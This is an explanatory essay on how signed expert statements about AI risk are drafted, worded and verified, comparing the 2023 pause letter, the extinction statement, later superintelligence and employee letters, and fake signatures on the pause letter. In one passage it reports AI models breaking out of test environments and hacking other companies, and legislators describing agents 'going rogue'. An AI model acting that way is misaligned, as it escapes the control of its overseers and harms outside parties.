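# Signed expert statements on catastrophic technology risk: how they are drafted and what they show about expert belief

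## What signed expert statements are, and the main ones on AI since 2023

Scientists who fear a technology have long warned the public by writing a short text and signing it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published such a text about artificial intelligence, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day.

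The sentence contains no probability, date or argument, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at one in two. The names show that these people would publicly endorse the sentence, but they don't show how many others the center approached or how many of those declined. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did mention one absence, noting that no leader from Meta had signed. Still, the heads of three rival companies had publicly agreed that their own line of work belonged in a list with nuclear war, and each could see that the other two had signed.

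### The parts of a statement

A signed statement is a short text that people publicly endorse by signing it. Newspapers also call such texts open letters, petitions or declarations, but the label matters much less than which words the signatories have endorsed. The operative sentence is the one they put their names to, or the one that makes the request. A preamble usually explains the background, and it is often unclear whether the signatories endorse that as well.

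The 2023 text is easy to divide because a line reading "The statement" separates the preamble from the one-sentence statement. The preamble now runs to 78 words and the statement to 22, an imbalance that DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted at the time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies address the US government, is harder to divide. The heading "Statement" is followed by two paragraphs of background, including the claim that AI capabilities may accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and then by the request, set off as a quotation. A signatory could fairly say that the signature covers only the request, and a journalist could just as fairly take it to cover everything under the heading.

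The organiser is the person or body that drafts the text, invites signatories and hosts the list. Organisers usually hold views beyond those their signatories have agreed to, and careful organisers say so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a letter in March 2023 that asked for a pause in training the largest models. Nine days after the date on the letter, it published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which opens with a warning that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours of AI, attached a similar note to their own answers to common questions.

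The organiser of a statement is sometimes hard to identify. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had "joined" the coalition. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) says the center had organised the entire effort. Both contact addresses on the statement's site belong to the center, which supports Constantin's account.

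The launch list is the set of names that the organiser gathers privately before publishing a statement and opening it to anyone eligible to sign. The MisAnthropic site showed 92 names on its first day, probably close to the launch list. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported about 430 by the next evening. The launch list depends heavily on whom the organiser knew and chose to invite, while later signatures depend on who heard the news and cared enough to fill in a form.

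### Surveys, consensus reports and individual warnings

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, and released a national US poll alongside it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans in the poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The list of signatories can't be turned into a similar percentage, because a signed statement counts only the people who agree, whereas a survey chooses a sample and counts every answer.

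In a consensus report, experts argue their case at length and negotiate over their disagreements until they have a text that all of them can accept, or at least one that records where they differ. The same people often work on both consensus reports and signed statements. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, both signed the Red Lines call. The call is only four paragraphs long, so the report gives them more room for evidence and qualifications.

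An individual warning comes from one person, who chooses every word. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, both signed a joint statement and gave an individual warning. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatory list, captured on 28 July 2026, in which Coxon is one of 1,134 names. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 9 September Coxon announced a resignation from the company over the concern that AI could cause human extinction. The resignation shows a reason and a personal sacrifice, which a name on a list does not, but it is evidence about only one person.

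Letters from companies are a borderline case, and I think the definition should leave them out.

In July 2026, Microsoft led an open letter defending AI models that anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that signed it. A company's signature shows what its management decided, not what any particular engineer there believes.

### Common knowledge

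In the preamble to its May 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety said the statement was meant to open up discussion and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase above its *Statement on Superintelligence*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave creating common knowledge as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

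A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that Ana and Ben work in the same laboratory and each privately thinks their project is dangerous, but assumes the other is content. Either might lose their job by objecting alone, so both keep quiet.

Now a friend tells Ana and Ben, separately, that the other is worried. But Ana doesn't know that Ben has been told. For all Ana knows, Ben will stay silent because he still thinks Ana is content, so Ana stays silent too. This changes when both names appear on a public page that both of them read. Neither learns anything new about the project, but each sees the other's name and knows the other has seen theirs, so each can now expect the other to speak up too.

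A list can therefore be useful to the people on it even when it is poor evidence of what experts in general believe. Ana and Ben each need to know that the other signed, even if the list doesn't represent the whole laboratory. An anonymous signature adds to the count, but Ana can't tell from it that Ben signed. Of the 1,134 people in akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 were anonymous. Even a named signature makes it common knowledge only that Ben signed those words, not how worried he is.

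### Asserting, requesting and binding

People sign statements to assert a belief, request an action, or commit themselves to doing something. Many statements combine the first two. Each of these acts is evidence of something different, and a person can agree to one but not another.

The extinction statement is an assertion. The phrase "should be a global priority" is close to a request, but it does not specify who must act or include anything that could later be checked. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is mainly a specific request. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Signatories of the Red Lines call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

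Signatories do not always agree on what they have asked for. The superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition" until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described it in Hardin's release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The MisAnthropic signatories state a belief about one company's conduct and then urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". They do not say whether that means refusing to buy the shares, to work there or to support the laws it favours.

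None of the seven AI statements in the table below binds the people who signed it, although in 1974 a group of molecular biologists publicly postponed some of their own experiments. The lack of a commitment is most noticeable in *Pacing the Frontier*, because many of its signatories could slow AI research themselves. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but made no promises about their own pace.

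Their text attributes this to competition, which presses every company and country not to slow down alone. That position is coherent, because a person can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to be the only one who follows it. But someone who only wanted to look responsible could sign the same request just as easily, so the signature alone doesn't distinguish the two. A promise with a date would be better evidence. Schulman, for one, wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

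### We Must Act Now

The economists' statement of July 2026 shows how much an assertion and a request can differ. Four people organised it: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia (then on leave at Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, sixteen of them Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

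In the first three of the text's four sentences, the signatories assert that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, and that it could displace jobs on a large scale and greatly raise living standards. In the fourth, they call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. Many of the signatories belong to these groups, so the call applies to them too. But they don't commit to any particular research or policy, so nobody could show that a signatory had failed to follow through.

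Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who seldom agree about economic policy, both signed. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026). Axios attributed this range of signatories to the text, which the organisers had kept "tight and vague", and Poets&Quants (2026) noted that it lacked policy prescriptions. The vagueness becomes clear when signatories explain their own views. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote that the current focus on artificial general intelligence amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that AI needs redirecting. It is hard to imagine the two companies' chief economists signing that, but they and Acemoglu could all sign a sentence about steering AI in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

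John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked the step from belief to request. "AI might have big effects. It could have risks," Cochrane wrote, paraphrasing the assertion without disputing it, and then ridiculed the idea that policymakers should therefore act before they know what they are doing. Cochrane argued that nobody steered the steam engine and that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. The logical point does not depend on that history. Getting from "this could be enormous" to "governments should intervene now" requires a further premise about how well governments act under uncertainty, and the four sentences do not contain one.

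The signatories also wrote that displacement "could" happen, which is easy to mistake for a forecast. A month earlier, half of the sixteen leading economists in a Wall Street Journal survey expected no net change in jobs from AI, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). This doesn't contradict the statement, because the survey recorded best guesses, and an economist whose best guess is no net change can still agree that displacement is possible and that the possibility deserves attention.

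### The main AI statements side by side

The counts below come from the statements' own sites or their organisers, except where the table names a reporter. The last column records what the signatories do with the text.

| Statement | Launched | Organiser | Kind of signatory | Names on a stated date | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, technologists, members of the public | 31,810 on 3 August 2026 | Assert and request |
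| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | AI scientists, company heads, other public figures | More than 350 on 30 May 2023, according to Roose | Assert |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 22 September 2025 | The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, as lead organisers | Former heads of state, laureates, AI researchers, organisations | Over 300 people and 90 organisations on 30 July 2026 | Assert and request |
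| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, religious and political figures, members of the public | 71,390 on 26 July 2026 | Request |
| We Must Act Now | 13 July 2026 | Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham | Economists, AI researchers, executives | More than 200 on 13 July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Assert and request |
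| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | Issued in the signatories' own name | Employees of AI companies | 1,171 on 29 July 2026 | Request, with assertions in the preamble |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | 18 November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Academics, campaigners, authors, technology founders | 92 on 18 November 2026 | Assert and request |

Some dates and signature counts in this table differ between sources. The Future of Life Institute's page dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the date Bengio signed. The institute's page also dates the superintelligence statement 22 September 2025, a month before the launch reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from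 a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. On 3 August, the institute's page showed 134,015. Either the list nearly doubled in eight days or the two pages count different things, so any cited total needs its page and date.

The statements also differ in who may sign. Anyone can add a name to the superintelligence statement, whereas the Red Lines organisers invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission. Ranking the statements by number of signatures would therefore mostly measure how open each one was to signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to drawing on a known population, since its signatories work at a handful of companies, but they are spread unevenly across those companies. Of the 1,134 names in akrolsmir's copy, 533 belonged to Anthropic employees and 62 to Meta employees.

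## Wording a statement that many experts can sign

The number of people who sign a statement depends on its wording as well as on who may sign. Each extra claim lets readers learn more from a signature, but it also gives some invitees a reason to refuse. Most of a drafter's work is deciding which claims are worth including even if fewer people sign.

### What an added claim costs

Suppose an organiser invites 500 experts, 80% of them accept any one claim the drafter might include, and people sign only if they accept the whole text. A text with one claim gets 400 signatures. If the drafter adds a second claim that is independent of the first, meaning that accepting one makes a person no more or less likely to accept the other, 80% of those 400 people still sign, which leaves 320. Each further independent claim also keeps 80% of the remaining signatories, so three claims get 256 signatures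 and four get about 205.

Beliefs about a dangerous technology are seldom independent. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control is more likely than most to think governments should prepare for that, so many of the people who would reject the call to prepare would already have declined to sign because of the claim about control. If the same 100 people reject all four claims, including all four loses no more signatures than including one. A partial overlap also helps a good deal. If 95% of the people who accept the earlier claims also accept each new one, 343 people will still sign the four-claim text.

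A frightening claim puts off experts who are less worried, and a reassuring claim, perhaps added to win them back, puts off those who are more worried. If a statement makes four claims and each one puts off a different 100 of 500 experts, only 100 are left to sign.

| Who rejects the four claims | Names out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people reject all four | 400 |
| 95% of those still willing accept each further claim | 343 |
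| Each rejection is independent of the others | 205 |
| A different 100 people reject each claim | 100 |

The number of claims therefore matters less than how many of the remaining people would reject each one. Adding three more claims that 99% of them accept would remove only 12 of the 400 names, while adding one claim that half of them reject would remove 200.

These numbers are invented, and real people are more forgiving about wording than those in the model. For example, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, supported the 2025 superintelligence statement even though he preferred different wording. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, an essay on that statement, he wanted to avoid the narcissism of small differences, in which people who mostly agree fight over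 minor points.

The drafter's wording sets the weakest belief an expert can hold and still sign. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign "AI poses some risk of extinction" but not "AI poses at least a 10% risk of extinction". More experts would sign the weaker sentence, but readers would learn less about what each signer believes.

A small group that already agrees can use strong wording. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They called recent behaviour by AI agents "alarming" and "a warning shot to us all", and wrote of models "going rogue". It would be much harder to get a thousand employees of competing companies to agree on those words.

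### The pause letter of March 2023

The pause letter is several hundred words long, and a careful signatory had to accept many claims and proposals. The letter states that AI with human-competitive intelligence poses profound risks, that laboratories are in an out-of-control race, and that unelected technology leaders must not make the decisions at stake. It calls for a public and verifiable six-month pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists seven measures that policymakers and developers should put in place, including a dedicated regulator, watermarking, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

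That is about fifteen claims and requests. If 95% of experts accepted each one, independently of the rest, fewer than half would accept them all.

Even so, the letter collected far more names than the extinction statement. Anyone could sign it, and people evidently sign long texts without agreeing to every line. But Roose noted that few people from the leading AI laboratories had signed it. The length may not explain that, since the letter asked those laboratories to stop.

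OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a more specific reason, saying that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, remarked that the extinction statement, which Altman did sign, is hardly more nuanced but does not call for a pause. A drafter who hears an objection like Altman's can make the disputed request more precise or remove it. Making the pause request more precise would have required deciding which training runs to stop and how to measure them, and each answer would have brought new objections.

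The phrase "at least six months" creates a similar problem. It lets people who want an indefinite pause sign the letter, so someone who wants exactly six months can't tell how long a pause the other signatories are asking for.

The letter may also have harmed people who never signed it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* includes an account by someone who declined to sign, was at first glad the letter existed, and later decided this had been a mistake. Critics had since used the letter as "a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023 or wanted one now. This is one participant's judgment, but it would help explain why later drafters avoided the word "pause".

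### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its statement two months after the pause letter. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "I initiated a statement", and then described this one. It is unclear from the testimony whether keeping it to one sentence was also Krueger's idea.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. First, he told Roose that the short text was meant to unite experts who share a general concern but disagree about the specific risks or what to do about them, and he told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details". Second, readers can lose the core message in a long statement. Hendrycks had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message".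 A long statement could have this second problem even if nobody disputed any of its claims.

The sentence begins with "mitigating", which means reducing a risk, so people who intend to keep building the technology can sign it. "The risk of extinction" gives no number but implies that there is some risk, so someone who puts the chance at zero could not honestly sign. The drafters also left out how AI might kill everyone, so signatories may have different causes in mind, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus or AI systems escaping human control.

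"Extinction" is the one word the drafters did not soften, and it excludes experts whose main worry is something else. The computational linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quoted, wanted attention on the real harms that corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The preamble leaves room for present harms by mentioning, as DW reported, "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but the operative sentence does not.

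The phrase "a global priority" does not rank AI risk against other problems. If the drafters had written "the global priority", every signatory would have had to put AI risk above climate change, poverty and war. With "a", the climate campaigner Bill McKibben could sign without ranking climate change below AI risk. The words "such as" also make pandemics and nuclear war only examples of other risks.

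The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war takes the place of a number, because most readers have a rough sense of how seriously governments treat those dangers. But "alongside" can mean that AI belongs on the same list, or that it is just as serious. The Center for AI Safety chose the stronger reading in its press release. The headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks called for "the same level of effort" that the world has devoted to nuclear risk, although the signatories had agreed to neither the headline nor his call. A comparison can also draw attention away from the claim it is supposed to support. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later said he had focused on pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

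The sentence proposes no remedy. Hendrycks hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies", while Meyer thought the lack of detail had attracted people like Altman, because the statement put no limit on what their companies could do later. That may be part of why they signed, but Altman would probably have signed a statement that included some remedy. Earlier the same month he had asked the US Senate to regulate AI, and Roose reported that he also supported licences for the makers of the largest models. It was harder to find a remedy that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three rival companies all wanted.

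### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to write a short statement that also made a real demand. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety credited the statement with both creating a consensus and calling for action. The operative sentence has 30 words, eight more than the extinction statement, but it is much more demanding.

The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" in a sentence that doesn't name anyone to impose it or define superintelligence. The preamble defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release Hardin wrote "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at two thirds of such tasks would fit Hardin's definition but not the preamble's, so two signatories could disagree about whether a project was forbidden.

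The prohibition is "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Both conditions are necessary for lifting it, but it need not be lifted once they are met. People who want superintelligence banned forever can therefore sign, as can people who expect both conditions to be met within ten years.

The first condition for lifting the prohibition is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done "safely and controllably". The drafters did not specify which sciences count, how many scientists must agree, or who would declare a consensus. The scientists would also have to trust a forecast, because the work would not yet have been done. The second condition is "strong public buy-in", but the drafters did not specify a country, a way to measure support, or a percentage. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted developers to wait. If 64% came to favour development instead, it is unclear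 whether that would count as strong buy-in, or whether Americans alone could lift a prohibition meant for the whole world.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, attacked the statement, arguing that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign" because it might require a global body with enormous power. Ball also could not see how existing research would continue under such a policy. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, Ball claimed that the condition about safety drew the objection, and that a flat "we shouldn't do this ever" would have drawn none.

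Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had supposed that the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball. According to the essay, Ball would probably have objected to a permanent ban as well, which seems right. Still, when a condition looks like a concession, readers will ask how anyone would check it, and if the statement doesn't explain how, the condition becomes the easiest part to attack.

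The statement's defenders replied that people can make a demand before working out its details. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they share a goal and then design policies to reach it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

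Both sides have a point, because they are arguing about different things. Tegmark is right that an undefined demand can still be sincere and worth making. But child labour laws eventually needed a minimum age, and people who supported the slogan could disagree about what it should be. Likewise, signing the superintelligence statement does not commit anyone to a particular treaty for carrying it out. The drafters postponed disagreements over such a treaty, which helped them collect signatures from people as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

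### "Pace" instead of "pause"

Nine months later Ball, by then working at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. His new job and further AI progress may have influenced his decision, but the wording had also changed. *Pacing the Frontier* does not call for a prohibition, so it sets no condition for lifting one.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A slowdown would happen only if someone later decided to use those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

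The preamble's claim that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" is worded just as cautiously. The word "may" lets people sign if they see a modest chance of that need, and "option" lets people sign even if they hope never to use it. "Buy time" describes the benefit of a delay without mentioning what anyone would have to stop doing.

Anthropic had been blunter in its own name than the employees' statement is. Sloan, in *Stop AI march*, quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, favours "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. The employees' statement keeps the option but never uses the word "pause", and "slow" appears only where the preamble describes the pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports Altman's remark that OpenAI researchers helped shape the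 letter, so people from at least two rival companies probably had to accept each phrase. Altman also spoke more plainly than the letter in the week of its release, mentioning having discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

"Pace" was a clever choice because pacing something means controlling its speed, without necessarily slowing or stopping it. The word also lacked the associations that "pause" had picked up since 2023. Two OpenAI employees signed the request for tools to pace AI development, though one was "not in favor of stopping" and the other could imagine urgently wanting an indefinite ban.

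Nolan found the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", and suggested that this might reflect the unsettled state of US policy. The words that introduce the request, "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", fit that suggestion because they present the request as the next step in something the administration was already doing.

### Is the wording too soft?

Soares argued, clause by clause, that the employees' statement should have been far more candid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduced the criticism with replies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Both think superintelligence could kill everyone, so they disagree mostly about drafting.

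The statement's opening sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares said this was how the statement phrased a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the softest sentence and was sad that it was not stronger. Soares also disliked "To realize AI's potential", because it treats AI as a good thing that needs a little care, when its potential includes killing us. Mowshowitz thought this objection was too harsh, but would have preferred "potential upside".

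Soares's most serious objection was to the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would think of the recent security failures, in which models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Signatories could use the same phrase to mean AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz did not deny this, calling the phrase "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defending that choice as the right one.

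Besides misleading readers, this kind of ambiguity keeps a statement from creating much common knowledge, since Ana can see that Ben signed without learning whether he fears a hacked server or human extinction. The damage is limited here because the earlier sentence about AI accelerating beyond human control, which Soares called solid, is much clearer. But the value of that sentence depends on whether the signatories endorsed the preamble.

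The two also disagreed about "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight". Soares thought both would be useless against rapidly self-improving machines, and that including them makes the problem look ordinary. Mowshowitz read them as necessary but not sufficient. People who agree that security is needed have a reason to act now, and they can learn later that it is not enough. That is reasonable as politics, but it relies on someone explaining the rest to them later.

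Soares would have preferred the preamble to refer to an "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that a drafter can be bold after "may need", because that hedge already keeps the signatories from claiming too much. Mowshowitz liked this sentence better than the actual one but thought the drafters were right to avoid it, since "stop" would have lost them a lot of signatories. They also disagreed about "pace", which Soares called a weasel word and Mowshowitz called "a very strong move".

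Soares complained that the statement fell far short of "real candor", by a standard that any mature field of engineering would apply to itself, but was glad that it existed and thanked the people who had worked on it. Mowshowitz judged the statement by what was achievable and placed it on the Pareto frontier, meaning that the drafters could not have said more, or said it more explicitly, without losing signatories or important names.

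That claim is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Several signatories wrote comments much stronger than the text, so some of them would have signed a stronger one. But Mowshowitz's claim depends on the least worried signatories, and nobody knows how many of them would have refused to sign a text that said "stop". Even if stronger wording would have lost signatories, 300 names under Soares's sentence might have been more informative to the government than 1,200 under the real one.

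An organiser could test two versions by sending each to a randomly chosen half of the invitation list and comparing the answers. The organiser could also publish a weak sentence and a strong one together, and let people sign either or both. In the example with 500 experts, readers might then see 400 names under the weak sentence, with 320 of them also under the strong one, and could tell who had signed only the weak one. A drafter can also print individual reservations next to the names, as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 did for a warning about hydrogen bombs.

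### A checklist for drafters

1. Subject. Decide whether to name who must act. "Mitigating the risk" has nobody doing the mitigating, so nobody can fail to do it. "The U.S. government" can fail, but naming it may lose people who distrust it or who want another country to lead.
2. Verb. Work out the least that anyone could do to satisfy it. A small research grant might count as "supporting an effort", whereas a prohibition requires someone to forbid something. If the least demanding reading would disappoint the signatories, choose another verb.
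3. Degree of certainty. Choose between "could", "may", "will" and a number, and hedge each claim only once. A sentence with "may", "option" and "emerging" in it has probably given away more than the drafter needed to.
4. Comparison. Write the most alarming headline that an editor could fairly base on it, and show that to a few cautious invitees before the launch. If they would disown the headline, change the comparison.
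5. Remedy. Leave it out, or ask for one thing. With seven requests, a person who dislikes any one of them has a reason not to sign, and readers won't know which one matters most.
6. Conditions. Specify who decides whether they hold, on what evidence, and what happens then. If the signatories can't agree on that, they should at least know that they are signing a principle and have left the test to others.
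7. Preamble. State on the signing form, and again on the published page, whether a signature covers it. If a claim in the preamble is the reason for the whole exercise, move it into the operative sentence and accept the loss of names. If the signatories don't endorse the preamble, publish it under the organiser's name.

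## Gathering and checking signatures

Once the text is finished, the organiser has to decide who may sign it, whom to ask first and how to tell real signatures from false ones.

### Who may sign

Only employees of AI companies can sign *Pacing the Frontier*. A narrow rule like this lets readers know what kind of person signed, but it also excludes people who would strengthen the list, such as academics who know the subject as well as any employee.

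Narrow eligibility rules are harder to apply to borderline cases. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all 1,134 signatories on launch day worked at companies building frontier models. But akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from that day includes a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. A few exceptions hardly matter in a list this long. Still, an organiser should decide before launch whether contractors, former employees and people on leave can sign, because removing someone afterwards looks like a judgment on that person.

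The rule also doesn't specify what jobs signatories must hold at these companies. They include recruiters, account executives and a content producer as well as researchers, although SiliconANGLE's headline calls them "AI researchers". Hundreds give only an employer, so the list doesn't show how many are researchers.

The Center for AI Safety used a looser category for its extinction statement, describing the signatories as "experts and public figures". That category could include a climate campaigner like Bill McKibben, but readers have to work out for themselves which signatories are experts.

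### Building the launch list

Approaching well-known people first makes sense because hesitant invitees will want to know who else is signing, and a few respected names may persuade them more than another argument. Journalists also tend to identify a letter by its most famous signatories. Two months after the pause letter, Meyer described it to readers as the one that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other technology luminaries had signed.

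The first names on a statement can also put people off. In *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that most of the signatories had "simply been outcompeted" and would otherwise probably not have signed. That was unfair to Yoshua Bengio and the many other academics on the list, but people can easily suspect such motives when an early signatory has a commercial interest.

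A politically mixed list is harder to start, because a conservative may not want to be the only one among liberals, or a liberal the only one among conservatives. An organiser could accept signatures on condition that certain other people sign too. Similarly, an employee might agree to sign if at least 50 colleagues did, and the organiser would reveal nothing until enough had agreed.

This only works if the organiser keeps the list private until the launch. Privacy also lets invitees change their minds without embarrassment. But most invitees then see the text only when it is nearly finished. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Inviting more people also makes a leak of the text more likely.

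### False names on the pause letter

The institute sent out the pause letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended. The names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates then appeared at the top of the list of signatories, as Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Altman's name was especially surprising because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out.

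But Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared near the top. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported two more impersonations, of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also names both men and adds that LeCun publicly opposed the letter. A LessWrong commenter quoted the Xi entry, which gave the signatory's country as the "Poeple's Republic of China".

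That makes five false names. The evidence is strongest for Altman and Gates, whose signatures the institute itself called fake, and weakest for Ja Rule, since Gorrell wrote only that the rapper "seems to have appeared".

The institute blamed the leak, saying people had maliciously added names before it was ready to publish. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because Altman's name reappeared after the official launch. According to the LessWrong discussion, the form also published submitted names automatically. A leaked link would have done much less damage if someone had checked the names first.

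The institute then stopped displaying new names but kept collecting them. In a notice on the page, it said it had directly verified the signatures near the top. This probably explains why counts from that week differ so much. Asia Business Daily reported about 1,800 signatures and VICE more than 30,000. On 31 March the institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, too many for a list of 1,800.

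By then people also doubted the real signatures. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they didn't trust any of it. A Reuters reporter had to confirm that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed.

### What a check can establish

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety said it had verified the signatories of its extinction statement "through email confirmation or personal contact". Its job was easier because it had hundreds of names to check rather than thousands. But either method would probably have stopped the fake Altman signature, because the impostor would have needed access to Altman's email or help from someone who knew him.

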